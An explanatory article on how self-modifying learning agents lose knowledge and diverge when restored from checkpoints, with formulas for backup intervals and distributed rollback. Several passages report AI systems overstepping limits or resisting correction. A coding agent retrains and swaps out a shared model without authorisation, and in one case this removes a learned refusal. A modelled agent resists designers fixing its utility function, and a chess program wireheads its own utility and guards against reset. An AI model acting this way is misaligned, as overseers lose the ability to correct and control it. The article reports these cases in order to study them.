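# Knowledge loss and divergence when a learning agent restores an earlier version of itself

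## What an earlier version of a learning agent lacks

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state at one moment, and a rollback replaces the running agent, or part of its state, with such a copy. Both ideas come from computing, where a database that crashes returns to its last good state and then replays a log of the transactions made since. A learning agent is a program that pursues goals over many steps and whose behaviour changes with experience. Returning it to an earlier version removes the fault that prompted the return, but the agent also loses whatever it has learned since the copy was made, including its knowledge of what it has done and promised since then.

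Suppose an agent handles purchasing for a furniture maker and saves a complete copy of itself every Sunday night. One Monday it installs an upgrade, which consists of extra training meant to speed up its reading of contracts. Over the next three weeks it learns to navigate the client's badly labelled stock database, becomes good at forecasting timber orders and signs two supply agreements. On the third Sunday it discovers that the upgrade damaged its judgement and led it to accept delivery terms it would previously have refused.

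The two Sunday copies made after the upgrade both contain the fault, so the newest clean copy is three weeks old. Saving every week did not limit the loss to a week, because the age of the copy the agent needs depends on the detection delay, the time between a fault entering the agent and its discovery. If the agent goes back to the clean copy, that copy becomes the restored version and the present agent becomes the abandoned version. The difference between them is their divergence, a term that applies to any two versions that share an ancestor and have since learned or acted separately.

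### Why an agent would keep copies of itself

The classic argument that a capable agent will want to change itself comes from Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, does better at its goal for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong incentive to improve. But a change that subtly alters its goals could make it behave badly, judged by its current goals, for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself closely before changing anything, to spell out its goals, and to protect its utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable the system finds them.

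The talk doesn't mention backups, but they fit its argument well. Deliberation makes a bad change less likely, and a checkpoint limits the damage if one happens anyway. Backups do complicate one of the exceptions that Omohundro allows to goal protection. An agent in a conflict might add to its utility function a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and show the result to a rival as a deterrent. The threat works only if the rival believes that the agent can't undo the change, which is harder to believe if the agent is known to keep an earlier copy of itself.

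Whether an agent would risk improving itself is disputed. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the answer depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: improving oneself, understanding the risk from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from the intended ones), and aligning an improved system. An agent that has the first two abilities but not the third has a reason not to improve itself. A reliable way to restore the earlier version would weaken that reason, since a bad successor would be a temporary mistake. The reason becomes strong again if restoring the earlier version means losing more as the successor learns, or if the successor refuses to be replaced.

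Current systems do change themselves, with mixed results. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what a neural network has learned. It tested the edits before submitting them and repaired a damaged copy of itself. Smaller models made no edit or broke themselves. The usual safeguard is a benchmark: the agent applies a change, runs the test and keeps the change if the score goes up, as TianPan.co's blog post *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) describes. One such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, maintains a growing archive of agent variants, which are in effect checkpoints. But a benchmark detects only changes in what it measures, and the purchasing agent's upgrade could easily have passed a test of how fast it reads contracts.

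### How the present agent prices a rollback

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematics. In their model every action has two parts: something the agent does to the world, and a choice of the policy it will follow from the next step on. A policy is a rule that takes the whole history of actions and observations and returns the next action. For the kind of agent that they call realistic, the value of an action *a* after a history *h* is, in simplified notation,

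Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π′) ]

h′ is the history after the world has responded, u is the agent's current utility function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. V(h′, π′) is the value of everything that follows if the newly chosen policy π′ takes over. The agent predicts that future using π′ but evaluates it with its current u.

An agent that scores the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, which Everitt and colleagues call "hedonistic", does best by rewriting that function to give every outcome the maximum score. An "ignorant" agent keeps its present goals but predicts the future as though its present policy will stay in place. Its calculations ignore the effects of modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and takes changes to its policy into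 account. If its initial policy is optimal, every later policy it switches to will do as well, by the original utility function, as the initial policy would have done. This theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own choices produce.

In this scheme, a rollback is another self-modification, because the agent chooses an old policy as its next one. The agent therefore evaluates the rollback by its current goals, not by the older version's. The purchasing agent, for example, compares a future in which it carries on with poor judgement to one in which its version from three weeks ago takes over.

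If the upgrade harmed only the agent's judgement, the old and new versions have the same goals, and the agent only has to compare the drawbacks of restoring the old version with those of keeping the new one. If the upgrade also changed the agent's goals, the present agent counts the return of the old goals as a loss. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, in which a realistic agent resists designers who find that they specified its utility function wrongly and want to change it. The problem is worse in their hedonistic example, where a chess program that has set its own utility to the maximum only has to make sure that nobody sets it back. Even if its goals are intact, the purchasing agent has to estimate the drawbacks of each option with the judgement that the upgrade harmed, which is a good reason to let the client or an operator check the estimate.

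The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, though the paper calls for relaxing this assumption. An optimal agent with that knowledge would never have installed the faulty upgrade and would have little use for checkpoints, which help agents that have to guess the effects of a modification.

The model also understates what a rollback loses. A policy in the model takes the entire history as input, so a restored policy would still have access to everything that had happened since it was last in use. (For the same reason, Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, since the agent follows one policy throughout and only the history gets longer.) A real rollback usually removes part of the history along with the bad change. To represent this, the model would have to let the agent choose a policy that cannot use the last three weeks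 of history. A realistic agent would choose such a policy only if losing that history did less harm than the fault. The amount of harm depends first on where the agent stored what it had learned.

### Where learning is stored

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) sorts methods partly by what they update. Self-training changes the weights, while other methods change an agent's memory and skills, or the design of the agent around the model. For a rollback, it helps to distinguish changes in four places: the weights, written memory, tools and settings, and the outside world.

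Learning in the weights is the hardest to inspect. The purchasing agent's improved judgment about timber orders may be spread over billions of numbers, none of which is labeled as relating to timber. Written memory is easy to inspect because it consists of notes, files and records that the agent saves as text and reads back when it needs them. An operator can open a file and copy or delete individual lines.

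Tools and settings include the program code around the model, its standing instructions, its permissions and its connections to other systems. Much of what an agent learns can be stored in them. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) edited its own code, and its score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults to repair, rose from 17% to 53% without training the weights. Restoring the original code would erase that whole gain, whereas restoring older weights would leave the edited code in place.

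Some agents learn both in their weights and in the code around them. *SIA-W*, a framework from 2026, first improves an agent's tools, prompts and surrounding code, and then trains the weights on feedback from the task. On LawBench, a test of legal classification, agents improved in both ways scored 16 percentage points higher than those with changes to the surrounding code alone. An operator who rolled back only the weights of such an agent might expect to lose about 16 points and keep the other gains, provided that the newer tools still work with the older weights, a combination that nobody has tested.

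The outside world is everything a rollback does not restore: other people, other systems and the effects of past actions. It includes the two supply agreements and the suppliers' memories of what the agent told them.

People use the word "checkpoint" for different things. In machine learning it normally means the weights, plus the internal state of the training procedure if training is to continue. Developers of agent software often use it for a saved conversation and its working files, and leave out the weights because their agents never change them. A snapshot of a whole machine includes the memory, the tools and any weights stored there. None of these restores the outside world. The recovery boundary is the line between the state that a checkpoint restores and the state that it leaves as it is. Most of the effects of a restore depend on where this boundary lies.

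In the running case, the weights, notes and tools are inside the boundary because the agent saves a complete copy of itself. The client's database and the signed agreements are outside. If the agent had kept its notes on the client's server, they would have been outside too, and the restored version could have read them right away. An operator can also choose the boundary deliberately in a selective restore, which returns some of the agent's state to an earlier version and keeps the rest as it is.

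### Four kinds of loss

The simplest things the restored version loses are facts, such as that the database column marked "width" holds the thickness of the board. It can relearn this by asking or by repeating the same mistake, which would take perhaps an hour. Other facts are lost permanently. If a supplier mentioned over the phone in the first week that its mill would close in the spring, and nobody wrote it down, the agent may not get another chance to learn it.

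A skill is harder to restore than a fact because it often can't be stated in a sentence. Suppose the abandoned version learned to forecast timber orders well over three weeks of forecasts and corrections. If that ability is stored in the weights, reading a note about it will help only partly, and the restored version will need new practice or training. If it is stored in a small program that the agent wrote, copying one file will restore it.

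The agent's past actions and promises are also facts, but they deserve separate treatment because other parties know about them too. The suppliers know that the agent signed two agreements, but the restored version does not. Left alone, it may order the same timber from a competitor or sincerely tell a supplier that no agreement exists, even though it is still bound by what it signed. Ordinary relearning cannot help, since practice at purchasing will not teach the agent which agreements it made.

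Finally, the earlier version lacks compatibility with other systems that have changed since it was saved. Suppose that in the second week the client moved its stock database to a new interface, and the agent adjusted its connection. The suppliers' ordering software now requires the new format, but the restored version sends the old one. Because this loss comes from changes in other systems, it can be large even when the agent itself learned very little. Returning a single setting to its old value may be enough to stop every order.

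These losses can also compound one another. A restored version that does not know about the new interface must work out why its orders fail before it can repair its connection, a repair that could otherwise take minutes, and it may blame the supplier.

### Divergence in both directions

A neural network often loses earlier abilities when it is trained on new material, because the adjustments that fit the new examples disturb the numbers that the old abilities relied on. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The older version may therefore have abilities that the abandoned version lacks, despite the latter's three extra weeks of learning. During the upgrade, the purchasing agent learned to read contracts faster, but it may have lost its ability to decipher handwritten delivery notes, which nobody has asked it to do since.

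If A is the set of knowledge and skills in the checkpoint and B is the set in the later version, a rollback loses everything in B that is missing from A and recovers everything in A that is missing from B. The sound judgement about delivery terms belongs to the second group, so the fault that prompts the rollback may itself be a case of forgetting. This is a simplification, because a skill can be partly kept, but it shows why the age of a checkpoint alone does not determine how much a rollback loses. It also shows why a rising score is poor evidence that an agent has lost nothing, so Wen uses both retained capabilities and task gains to judge self-improvement.

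Ideally the agent would have both A and B, without the fault. Merging tries to achieve this by combining separately trained versions into one model, usually by arithmetic on their weights. Another method is to keep an experience log, a record of the data, events and actions from which the agent learned. The restored version can replay the log or learn from it again, as long as the log lies outside the recovery boundary. A database replays its log exactly, but an agent has to be more careful. The last three weeks of the purchasing agent's log contain many decisions that its damaged judgement produced, and training on them could bring the fault back.

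### A coding agent that replaced its own model

In the running case, the agent installs the upgrade openly and knows the date. An experiment by the AI security company Irregular suggests that operators cannot count on either. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which Irregular published in September 2026, describes a system that ran two instances of one open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone may download and alter). One instance powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the coding agent had to maintain. Both loaded from the same checkpoint.

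The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented, and scored 0% on kelp queries held back for testing. The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training, changing weights or deploying a new model, but the agent could do all of these, because it had access to the training software, the weights and the deployment system as well as the application's code and evaluation tools. It identified the shared model as the source of the problem, trained it further and replaced the old version with the new one. The new model then powered both the application and future instances of the coding agent.

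Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they completed the full update less reliably. The researchers also demonstrated side effects of such retraining. One retrained model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the source, and in another demonstration the retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned.

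The experiment provides limited evidence about deployed systems. Irregular built the environment and put everything needed for retraining within the agent's reach. An application that scores zero on a made-up language is also close to an ideal case for retraining, and an engineer might well have chosen the same repair. The experiment shows that an ordinary maintenance request can lead to a change of weights that nobody separately authorised, but not how often that happens in companies that run their own models.

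The result matters for rollbacks in two ways. First, an operator who did not know about a change has no particular reason to have saved a copy just before it, and may not know which existing copies are clean. Second, rolling back a shared model affects every application that uses it. In Irregular's system, the altered behaviour reached every service and coding agent that ran on the model, and so would the restored weights. Restoring them would correct the leaked information and the missing refusal in the model, but the application would lose what it had learned about kelp from the retraining. If the furniture maker's help desk ran on the same weights as the purchasing agent, a rollback to correct bad judgement about delivery terms would also remove three weeks of training from the help desk, which had nothing wrong with it.

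## How the cost of restoring grows with the age of the backup

The purchasing agent saved itself every Sunday and still lost three weeks. The age of the copy an agent needs is the time from the last clean save to the fault, plus the detection delay, and saving more often shortens only the first part. People who run long computations have worked on this problem since the 1970s. A simulation that runs on thousands of processors for weeks will probably have several hardware faults before it finishes, so its operators save its state at intervals and restart from a copy when something breaks. They measure the loss in hours of work, so their mathematics is a good starting point for an agent that loses hours of learning.

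### How often to save

Suppose that a save takes C hours, that faults arrive at random and on average μ hours apart, and that the operator saves after every T hours of work. Saving then uses up about C/T of the running time. A fault is as likely to strike early in an interval as late, so on average it destroys T/2 hours of work. Since this happens once in μ hours, it wastes a further T/(2μ) of the running time. The total is

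waste = C/T + T/(2μ)

With a short interval the job spends its time saving, and with a long one each fault destroys a lot of work. The waste is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2μ), equals zero, which gives

T = √(2Cμ)

The two kinds of waste are equal at this interval. Young (1974) first derived the rule, by a longer route, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. The argument above follows Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*. Young applied the rule to an IBM 360/50 that failed about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save, and got an interval of 21 minutes. He assumed that operators notice a failure almost immediately and that failures are independent, although he remarked that in practice they cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't.

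Young's formula is an approximation that works when saves are short compared with the time between faults. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, allowed for faults that strike during a restart and for several faults in one interval. For C below 2μ, the refined formula is

T = √(2Cμ) · [1 + ⅓√(C/2μ) + ⅑(C/2μ)] − C

The time needed to restart does not affect the best interval between saves, and a job that follows Daly's formula takes at most 0.2% longer than the shortest possible run. Daly's refinement of Young's formula matters on very unreliable machines. In Daly's simulations of a system that failed every 15 minutes and took five minutes to save, the refined model stayed accurate but Young's first-order model did not. An agent that has a fault once a month can use Young's formula.

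Developers of large language models still use Young's formula. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives it again for the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, which was saved every 48 minutes during training. *Leto* (2026), which presents a system for recovering interrupted training runs, uses the formula to set the save intervals of several systems it compares with its own. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports on a cluster of 504 graphics processors, where runs broke off every 56 hours on average and a save took about 18 seconds. The formula recommends saving every 45 minutes, but for most of the period the operators saved every 133.5 minutes. The average loss over 23 broken runs was 0.98 hours, close to half the interval they used. They wasted 2.2% of running time, compared with the roughly 1.3% that the formula predicts for the best interval, so using an interval three times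 too long added less than one percentage point.

### Faults that come to light late

Some hardware faults change a number without stopping the job, so they are harder to notice than a crash. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports that such faults disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models every one to two weeks, and that Meta counted six in a 54-day run. A copy made between the fault and its discovery may contain the fault, as the purchasing agent's two later Sunday copies did.

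Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, worked out what the delay costs. If d is the mean detection delay, D the downtime after a fault and R the time it takes to load a copy, then

average loss per fault = T/2 + d + D + R

Their paper corrects an earlier result. Lu, Zheng and Chien (2013), in *When is multi-version checkpointing needed?*, had concluded that operators should save less often when faults take longer to find, at intervals of roughly √(2C(μ + d)). This looks reasonable, since d lengthens the whole cycle from one fault to the next. But if the operator keeps every copy, and both the time between faults and the delay follow an exponential distribution, the expected time to complete a stretch of w hours and save it is

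e^(R/μ) · (D + μ + d) · (e^((w+C)/μ) − 1)

The delay appears only in the middle factor, which does not depend on how the operator divides up the work. A longer delay therefore lengthens every possible schedule by the same proportion, so the shortest schedule remains the shortest and the best interval is still the one Young gave. Aupy and colleagues compare the delay to extra downtime, which a job incurs once per fault regardless of its interval.

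Suppose the purchasing agent runs continuously, takes one hour to save, picks up a fault every 800 hours on average and discovers it 100 hours later. Young's formula gives an interval of 40 hours between saves, and Daly's gives 39.3. With a 40-hour interval, the average loss per fault is 120 hours, plus downtime and loading. Of those 120 hours, 20 are half the interval between saves and 100 are the delay in discovering the fault, so the delay accounts for five-sixths. The table also includes the time the agent spends saving between faults.

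| Hours between saves | Hours spent saving, per fault | Average hours from last clean save to fault | Mean delay | Total hours per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 150 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 140 |
| 80 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 150 |
| 168 (weekly) | 5 | 84 | 100 | 189 |

The agent's weekly backups are too infrequent. Backing up more often would gain it about 49 hours per fault, but no schedule gets the total below 140 hours.

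In the note *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) at the chip maker NVIDIA instead argue that when the delay in noticing a fault is longer than the usual interval between saves, the operator should lengthen the interval until it at least matches the delay. Their formula counts the loss from delay in whole intervals, rounding down. With saves 40 hours apart, a 100-hour delay counts as two intervals, or 80 hours lost. With saves 101 hours apart, it counts as no loss. This drop comes from the rounding, since a fault that nobody notices for 100 hours spoils 100 hours of work whether or not a save happens in between. Aupy and colleagues therefore have the better argument. Longer intervals do help when storage is short, but for a different reason.

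### How many copies to keep

Full copies of a large model take up a lot of space. On the cluster that Lablup studied, storage use grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly because of accumulated checkpoints. If the operator keeps only the latest k copies, a fault may turn out to be older than all of them. At the moment of discovery the oldest copy is at least (k − 1)T hours old, so for exponentially distributed delays

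chance that no copy is clean ≤ exp(−(k − 1)T/d)

For the purchasing agent, with T = 40 and d = 100, the bound is about 20% if it keeps five copies and 2% if it keeps eleven. It would have about eleven faults over a year. With five copies, roughly two of those faults could leave it without a clean copy, and each time it would have to start again from its original version.

The bound depends on the span of time that the copies cover. Five copies made 100 hours apart cover the same 400 hours as eleven copies made 40 hours apart and carry the same 2% risk, but they lose 18 more hours per fault. This is the valid argument for long intervals, and it also explains an odd result in the examples that Aupy and colleagues calculate for a large supercomputer. The machine suffers a fault about every nine hours, discovers it after 17 or 18 minutes on average and keeps three copies during a ten-day job.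 If a save takes ten minutes, the best interval is about 100 minutes and the risk of ever being left without a clean copy is 1 in 2,617. If a save takes one minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes and the risk rises to 1 in 2. Faster saves bring the three copies closer together, until an ordinary delay in discovering a fault is longer than the time they cover. To reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, the operator would have to save every 111 minutes and waste 15% of the machine's time, compared with less than 10% at the best interval.

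Another remedy is to space the copies unevenly. Aupy and colleagues suggest, as a topic for future research, keeping some older copies in place of the k most recent. The purchasing agent might keep five that are roughly 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 hours old. The chance that a fault is older than all five would be about 0.2%, but when a fault is detected late, the agent may have to restore a copy up to twice as old as the fault.

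Estimates of the number of copies needed vary with the delay in detecting a fault. Akturk and Karpuzcu (2017) note in *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* that two copies are enough if this delay never exceeds the interval between saves. A single copy is not enough, because a fault can occur just before a save and be detected just after it. Lu, Zheng and Chien found that the future supercomputers they modelled might need from two copies to more than a dozen for acceptable coverage.

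This assumes the operator can tell which copies are clean. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues point out that even unlimited storage would not make this possible, and they recommend testing the job's state just before each save. If a perfect test takes V hours, the best interval becomes √(μ(V + C)). For the purchasing agent, a one-hour test would leave the interval at 40 hours, cut the loss per fault from 120 hours to about 41, and lower the total waste from about 17% of its time to 10%. Tests can also find the last clean copy among those already saved. If a fault stays in every copy made after it entered, the operator can test the middle copy, search the later copies if it is clean or the earlier ones if it is not, and repeat. Four tests are enough to search eleven copies this way.

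These figures are a best case for a learning agent, because nobody has a one-hour test that finds every fault in an agent's judgement. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues say that most real tests miss some errors even in ordinary computations.

### Catching up while new material arrives

A simulation that goes back 120 hours has a fixed amount of work to redo. An agent in daily use is more like a system that processes a stream of payments or sensor readings, where new items keep arriving while it works through the backlog. *Daedalus* (2024), a tool that adjusts the number of machines assigned to such a system, therefore predicts recovery time from the capacity left over after handling the incoming load. *Chiron* (Geldenhuys, Thamsen and Kao, 2021) describes the same process as a shrinking series in which the system works through the backlog, then through what arrived in the meantime, and so on.

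Their reasoning extends to a learning agent, though only as an illustration. Suppose that the restored version is a hours behind and relearns r times as fast as new material arrives. It needs a/r hours to get through the original backlog. Another a/r hours' worth of material has arrived by then, which takes a/r² hours to learn, and the terms add up to

a/r + a/r² + a/r³ + … = a/(r − 1)

An agent restored from a 120-hour-old backup catches up in about 13 hours if r is 10 and in 120 hours if r is 2. If r is 1 or less it never catches up, because new material arrives at least as fast as the agent can learn the old. These values of r are invented, and real ones can only come from experiments on relearning. They are also likely to differ between kinds of knowledge within the same agent. The purchasing agent could reread three weeks of filed contracts in an afternoon, but if it learned how reliable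 its suppliers are from their deliveries, it would have to wait for new deliveries to relearn this.

The agent also works at a disadvantage until it has caught up. If the backlog shrinks steadily, catching up takes a/(r − 1) hours, and the agent is on average a/2 hours behind during that time. The product of the two, a²/(2(r − 1)), is a rough measure of the total disadvantage. At r = 10, it is 800 for a copy 120 hours old and 3,200 for one 240 hours old. On these assumptions, doubling the copy's age quadruples the total disadvantage, because the agent is further behind and stays behind for longer.

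Fast relearning also makes frequent saving less important. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe a computing case in which a job redoes lost work at twice its normal speed. The best interval between saves then grows in proportion to μ^(2/3), rather than to the square root of μ as in Young's formula, so the operator of a fairly reliable machine can save less often.

### Where the analogy with computing jobs fails

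A computing job recovers lost work by redoing it, and gets the same results. Akturk and Karpuzcu rely on this to save up to 24% of checkpoint storage by leaving out values that the machine can recalculate. An agent's experience is less repeatable. The purchasing agent can't replay the phone call about the mill, and a second negotiation with the same supplier would go differently. The agent can relearn exactly only what its experience log contains. The catch-up formula leaves out experience that isn't in the log, as well as the problems caused by promises and past actions.

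The more important difference is that an agent may have kept learning well in most respects after the fault. In a computation, operators presume that every result since the fault is wrong, so returning to a clean copy loses nothing of value from that period. Of the 120 hours in the example, the 20 before the fault are assumed to be sound. If 70 of the following 100 are sound too, restoring discards 90 hours of good learning to remove 30 hours of bad. Restoring then also loses good learning from the detection delay, and it makes sense to ask whether the agent should restore at all.

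Altenbernd and colleagues provide some evidence that a network can remain largely usable after a fault. They injected errors into the training of small language models and compared the results with error-free runs. Errors in every part of the calculation they tested shifted the weights, but for most kinds of error the model's score stayed close to normal. The runs lasted 1,000 steps on a model with 60 million parameters, so harm could still appear later. A randomly flipped bit is also a poor model of an upgrade that teaches an agent bad judgement.

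Young's hardware failures came at random, but an agent that modifies itself often knows when it is about to take a risk. If it saves just before each upgrade, the T/2 term almost disappears for faults caused by the upgrade. The delay remains, and faults can still arise from everyday learning or from unplanned changes, like the retraining in Irregular's experiment.

### Whether to restore or repair

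Since some of the later learning is worth keeping, an operator has three options: restore the old copy, repair the current version or live with the fault. Restoring is the best choice only if

loss from restoring < harm of keeping the fault, and
loss from restoring < cost of repairing the current version

Suppose that a restore costs the furniture maker a fixed $600 in interruption and checking, plus $10 for every hour of learning lost. Leaving the fault in place will cost $6,000 in poor delivery terms, and retraining the current version on corrected contracts will cost $3,000. Restoring a copy 120 hours old costs $1,800, so the agent should restore. At 240 hours, or ten days, restoring costs as much as retraining, and for any older copy retraining is cheaper. In the original case the clean copy was three weeks old, about 504 hours. Restoring it would have cost $5,640, nearly twice as much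 as retraining and only slightly less than leaving the fault in place.

In general, if F is the fixed cost of a restore, v the value of an hour's learning and B the smaller of the other two costs, the oldest copy worth restoring has an age of

a* = (B − F)/v

Faster learning therefore shortens the useful life of a backup. If the value of what the purchasing agent learns per hour, v, doubles to $20, the limit falls from 240 hours to 120, which is the average age of the copy it would need. At $40 the limit is 60 hours, and repair would be cheaper than restoring after about two faults in three. The formula treats lost learning as permanent. If the agent can relearn all of it, and the cost is its disadvantage in the meantime, the limit falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of v, because the disadvantage grows with the square of the backup's age.

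The limit would not shrink if B rose as fast as v. An agent that learns quickly may do more harm with a fault, since it acts on more of what it has learned, which would raise B. But it may also be quicker to repair, which would lower B and shorten the limit further.

Repair costs are also easy to misjudge. A repair can fail, and if the agent keeps learning during the attempt, the backup gets older. Fifty hours spent on a failed repair would add $500 to the cost of restoring afterwards, on top of the cost of the repair. The decision is much easier when the problem is discovered early. Altenbernd and colleagues use a detector that checks each training step for harmful updates. When it finds one, the system recomputes only that step. In their tests on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, this largely removed the effect of the harmful updates. They describe the typical alternative as stopping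 training, finding the cause and returning to an earlier checkpoint.

### One ageing backup and a renewed series

The claim that backups become less useful over time is most plausible for a single copy that nobody updates, such as the version of the purchasing agent that the client first installed. Once the agent has run continuously for a year, that copy is 8,760 hours old. Catching up from it would take about 40 days at r = 10 and another year at r = 2. By the dollar figures above, it stopped being worth restoring after the first ten days.

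Even a single copy does not necessarily keep losing value as it ages, because the knowledge it lacks also goes out of date. If what the agent learns stays relevant for 500 hours on average, the year-old copy lacks at most 500 hours' worth of material that still matters, and at r = 10 it could catch up in under 60 hours. It would also have to discard its outdated beliefs, which might take longer. Although an old copy is a poor replacement for the current agent, it remains useful as a last resort when a fault is so harmful that almost any loss is preferable, and as a source of abilities that the later version has forgotten.

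In a renewed series, by contrast, the newest clean copy is on average T/2 + d hours old at the moment of discovery, however long the agent has been running. For the purchasing agent, that average is 120 hours in both its first year and its tenth. The series therefore becomes less useful only if something else changes, such as how fast the agent learns, the price of repair or the time it takes to find a fault.

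Suppose the value of what the agent learns per hour quadruples while the price of a save stays the same. The best interval between saves then halves to 20 hours. The average loss per fault falls from 120 hours to 110, but each hour is worth four times as much, so the loss in money is more than three and a half times what it was. Eleven copies made 20 hours apart also cover only 200 hours, so the bound on the chance of having no clean copy rises from 2% to about 14%. The agent would need 21 copies to bring the bound back to 2%.

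Saving more often can do little about this. In the original example, if the agent could save continuously and instantly, it would avoid losing 40 hours per fault, 20 spent saving and 20 of lost work. Halving the detection delay would save it 50 hours.

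## Why promises and past actions survive a rollback

The figures so far include only the learning the purchasing agent loses. They leave out the two supply agreements, which stay in force whichever version of the agent is running. Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on a simpler form of this problem, in which several programs cooperate by exchanging messages and any of them may fail and restart from a saved copy. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) set out the theory in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. They call each program a process, and much of the theory deals with what happens to the other processes when one restarts from a saved copy.

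### When one party goes back alone

The states of several processes are consistent if every message that one of them has received is recorded as sent in its sender's state. A message that has been sent but not yet received does not make the states inconsistent, because it is still in transit. Recovery must bring the system to a consistent state that it could have reached without a failure, even if it was never in that state.

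Suppose the purchasing agent deals with two other software agents, one at a sawmill and one at a haulier, and saves a copy of itself every night.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sunday night | The purchasing agent saves a copy |
| Monday morning | The haulier's agent saves a copy |
| Monday afternoon | The haulier's agent offers the purchasing agent a lorry for Friday |
| Monday night | The purchasing agent saves another copy |
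| Tuesday morning | The sawmill's agent saves a copy |
| Tuesday noon | The furniture maker asks for oak, and the purchasing agent orders it from the sawmill |
| Tuesday afternoon | The sawmill's agent books the haulier's lorry |

On Tuesday evening the purchasing agent finds a fault and returns to its Monday night copy. The sawmill's agent now holds an order that the purchasing agent has no record of sending, so the sawmill's agent must return to its Tuesday morning copy to restore consistency. That copy doesn't include the booking, which the haulier's agent has already received, so the haulier's agent must return to its Monday morning copy, made before it offered the lorry. The purchasing agent's Monday night copy contains that offer, so the purchasing agent must go back again, to Sunday night.

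This is the domino effect. One fault undid everything the three agents had arranged together, even though each had saved a copy within the previous two days. The rollback could have gone further if the purchasing agent had prompted the lorry offer with an enquiry early on Monday, before the haulier's agent saved its copy. That copy would then contain an enquiry that, after the rollback, nobody had sent, so the haulier's agent would have to restore an even older one. In the worst case, every process returns to its starting point despite all the saved copies.

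Johnson and Zwaenepoel (1990), in *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing*, put the condition for consistency into a form that a program can check. Let s(i) be the number of messages that process i has received in its present state. Let d(j, i) be the highest such number that process i had reached when it sent any message that process j has received. The system is consistent if, for every pair of processes,

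d(j, i) ≤ s(i)

Between Sunday night and placing the order, the purchasing agent received two messages, the lorry offer and the request for oak, so the sawmill's agent depends on state 2 of the purchasing agent. Monday night's copy is in state 1, which is earlier, so the sawmill's agent has to go back. Johnson and Zwaenepoel also proved that there is always a single most recent consistent state that the system can recover, and that this state never moves backwards as the system runs. Cooperating programs therefore never have to negotiate how far back to go.

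The programs can avoid the domino effect by saving at the same moment and always returning to the last joint copy. But this assumes that everyone is willing to go back. A sawmill will still have an order on its books after a customer's software is restored to Monday's version, and it may already have cut the oak. When the purchasing agent goes back alone, the inconsistency remains, and the agent has to deal with it without a wider rollback.

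### Before acting on the outside world

Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which cannot take back the money it has dispensed. If the bank's system returns to a state from before the withdrawal, the account shows money that the customer has already taken, and the machine may pay it out again. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state it is acting from, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem.

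The precaution takes time, and how much depends on how the system saves. Processes that save independently, without a log, cannot give the guarantee. Processes that save together can give it only by delaying every outward action until they have made a joint copy, which Elnozahy and colleagues rate as very slow. The fastest method is to write each event to a log before anyone can see its effects. Systems also usually store each incoming message before the program processes it, because the outside world may be unable to repeat it. If the purchasing agent had done this, it would still know about the phone call in which a supplier mentioned that its mill would close.

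A complete copy of the agent saved just before it signs anything would also preserve any fault it already has, so this advice is risky to follow that way. The purchasing agent signed both agreements after the upgrade, so those copies would contain the damaged judgement along with the agreements. Restoring a version old enough to remove the fault would again remove the agreements.

Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, showed that this conflict is common in ordinary software. Their first rule is that before a user can see an action, the program must save the outcome of every chance event that influenced it. Their second is that the program must not save at any point where restarting could make a fault certain to recur. For faults in the application itself, programs that followed the first rule broke the second in more than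 90% of cases. For faults in the operating system, the figure was 3% to 15%, because these faults often stop a program before they corrupt its state.

The 90% figure applies when the operating system handles recovery without the programmer's help. As one remedy, Lowell and colleagues suggest saving only the data that the program must not lose and recomputing the rest from an older and probably cleaner state. The purchasing agent could do this by saving a record of each agreement separately from the judgement that produced it.

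### Rebuilding the lost period from a log

Under certain conditions, a log also lets a process recover its state from just before the failure, however old its last copy is. The process loads the copy, receives the same messages as before in the same order, and repeats its calculations. The other processes ignore any messages it sends a second time. In the example, the purchasing agent would load Monday night's copy, receive the request for oak again and place the same order, and nobody else would have to roll back.

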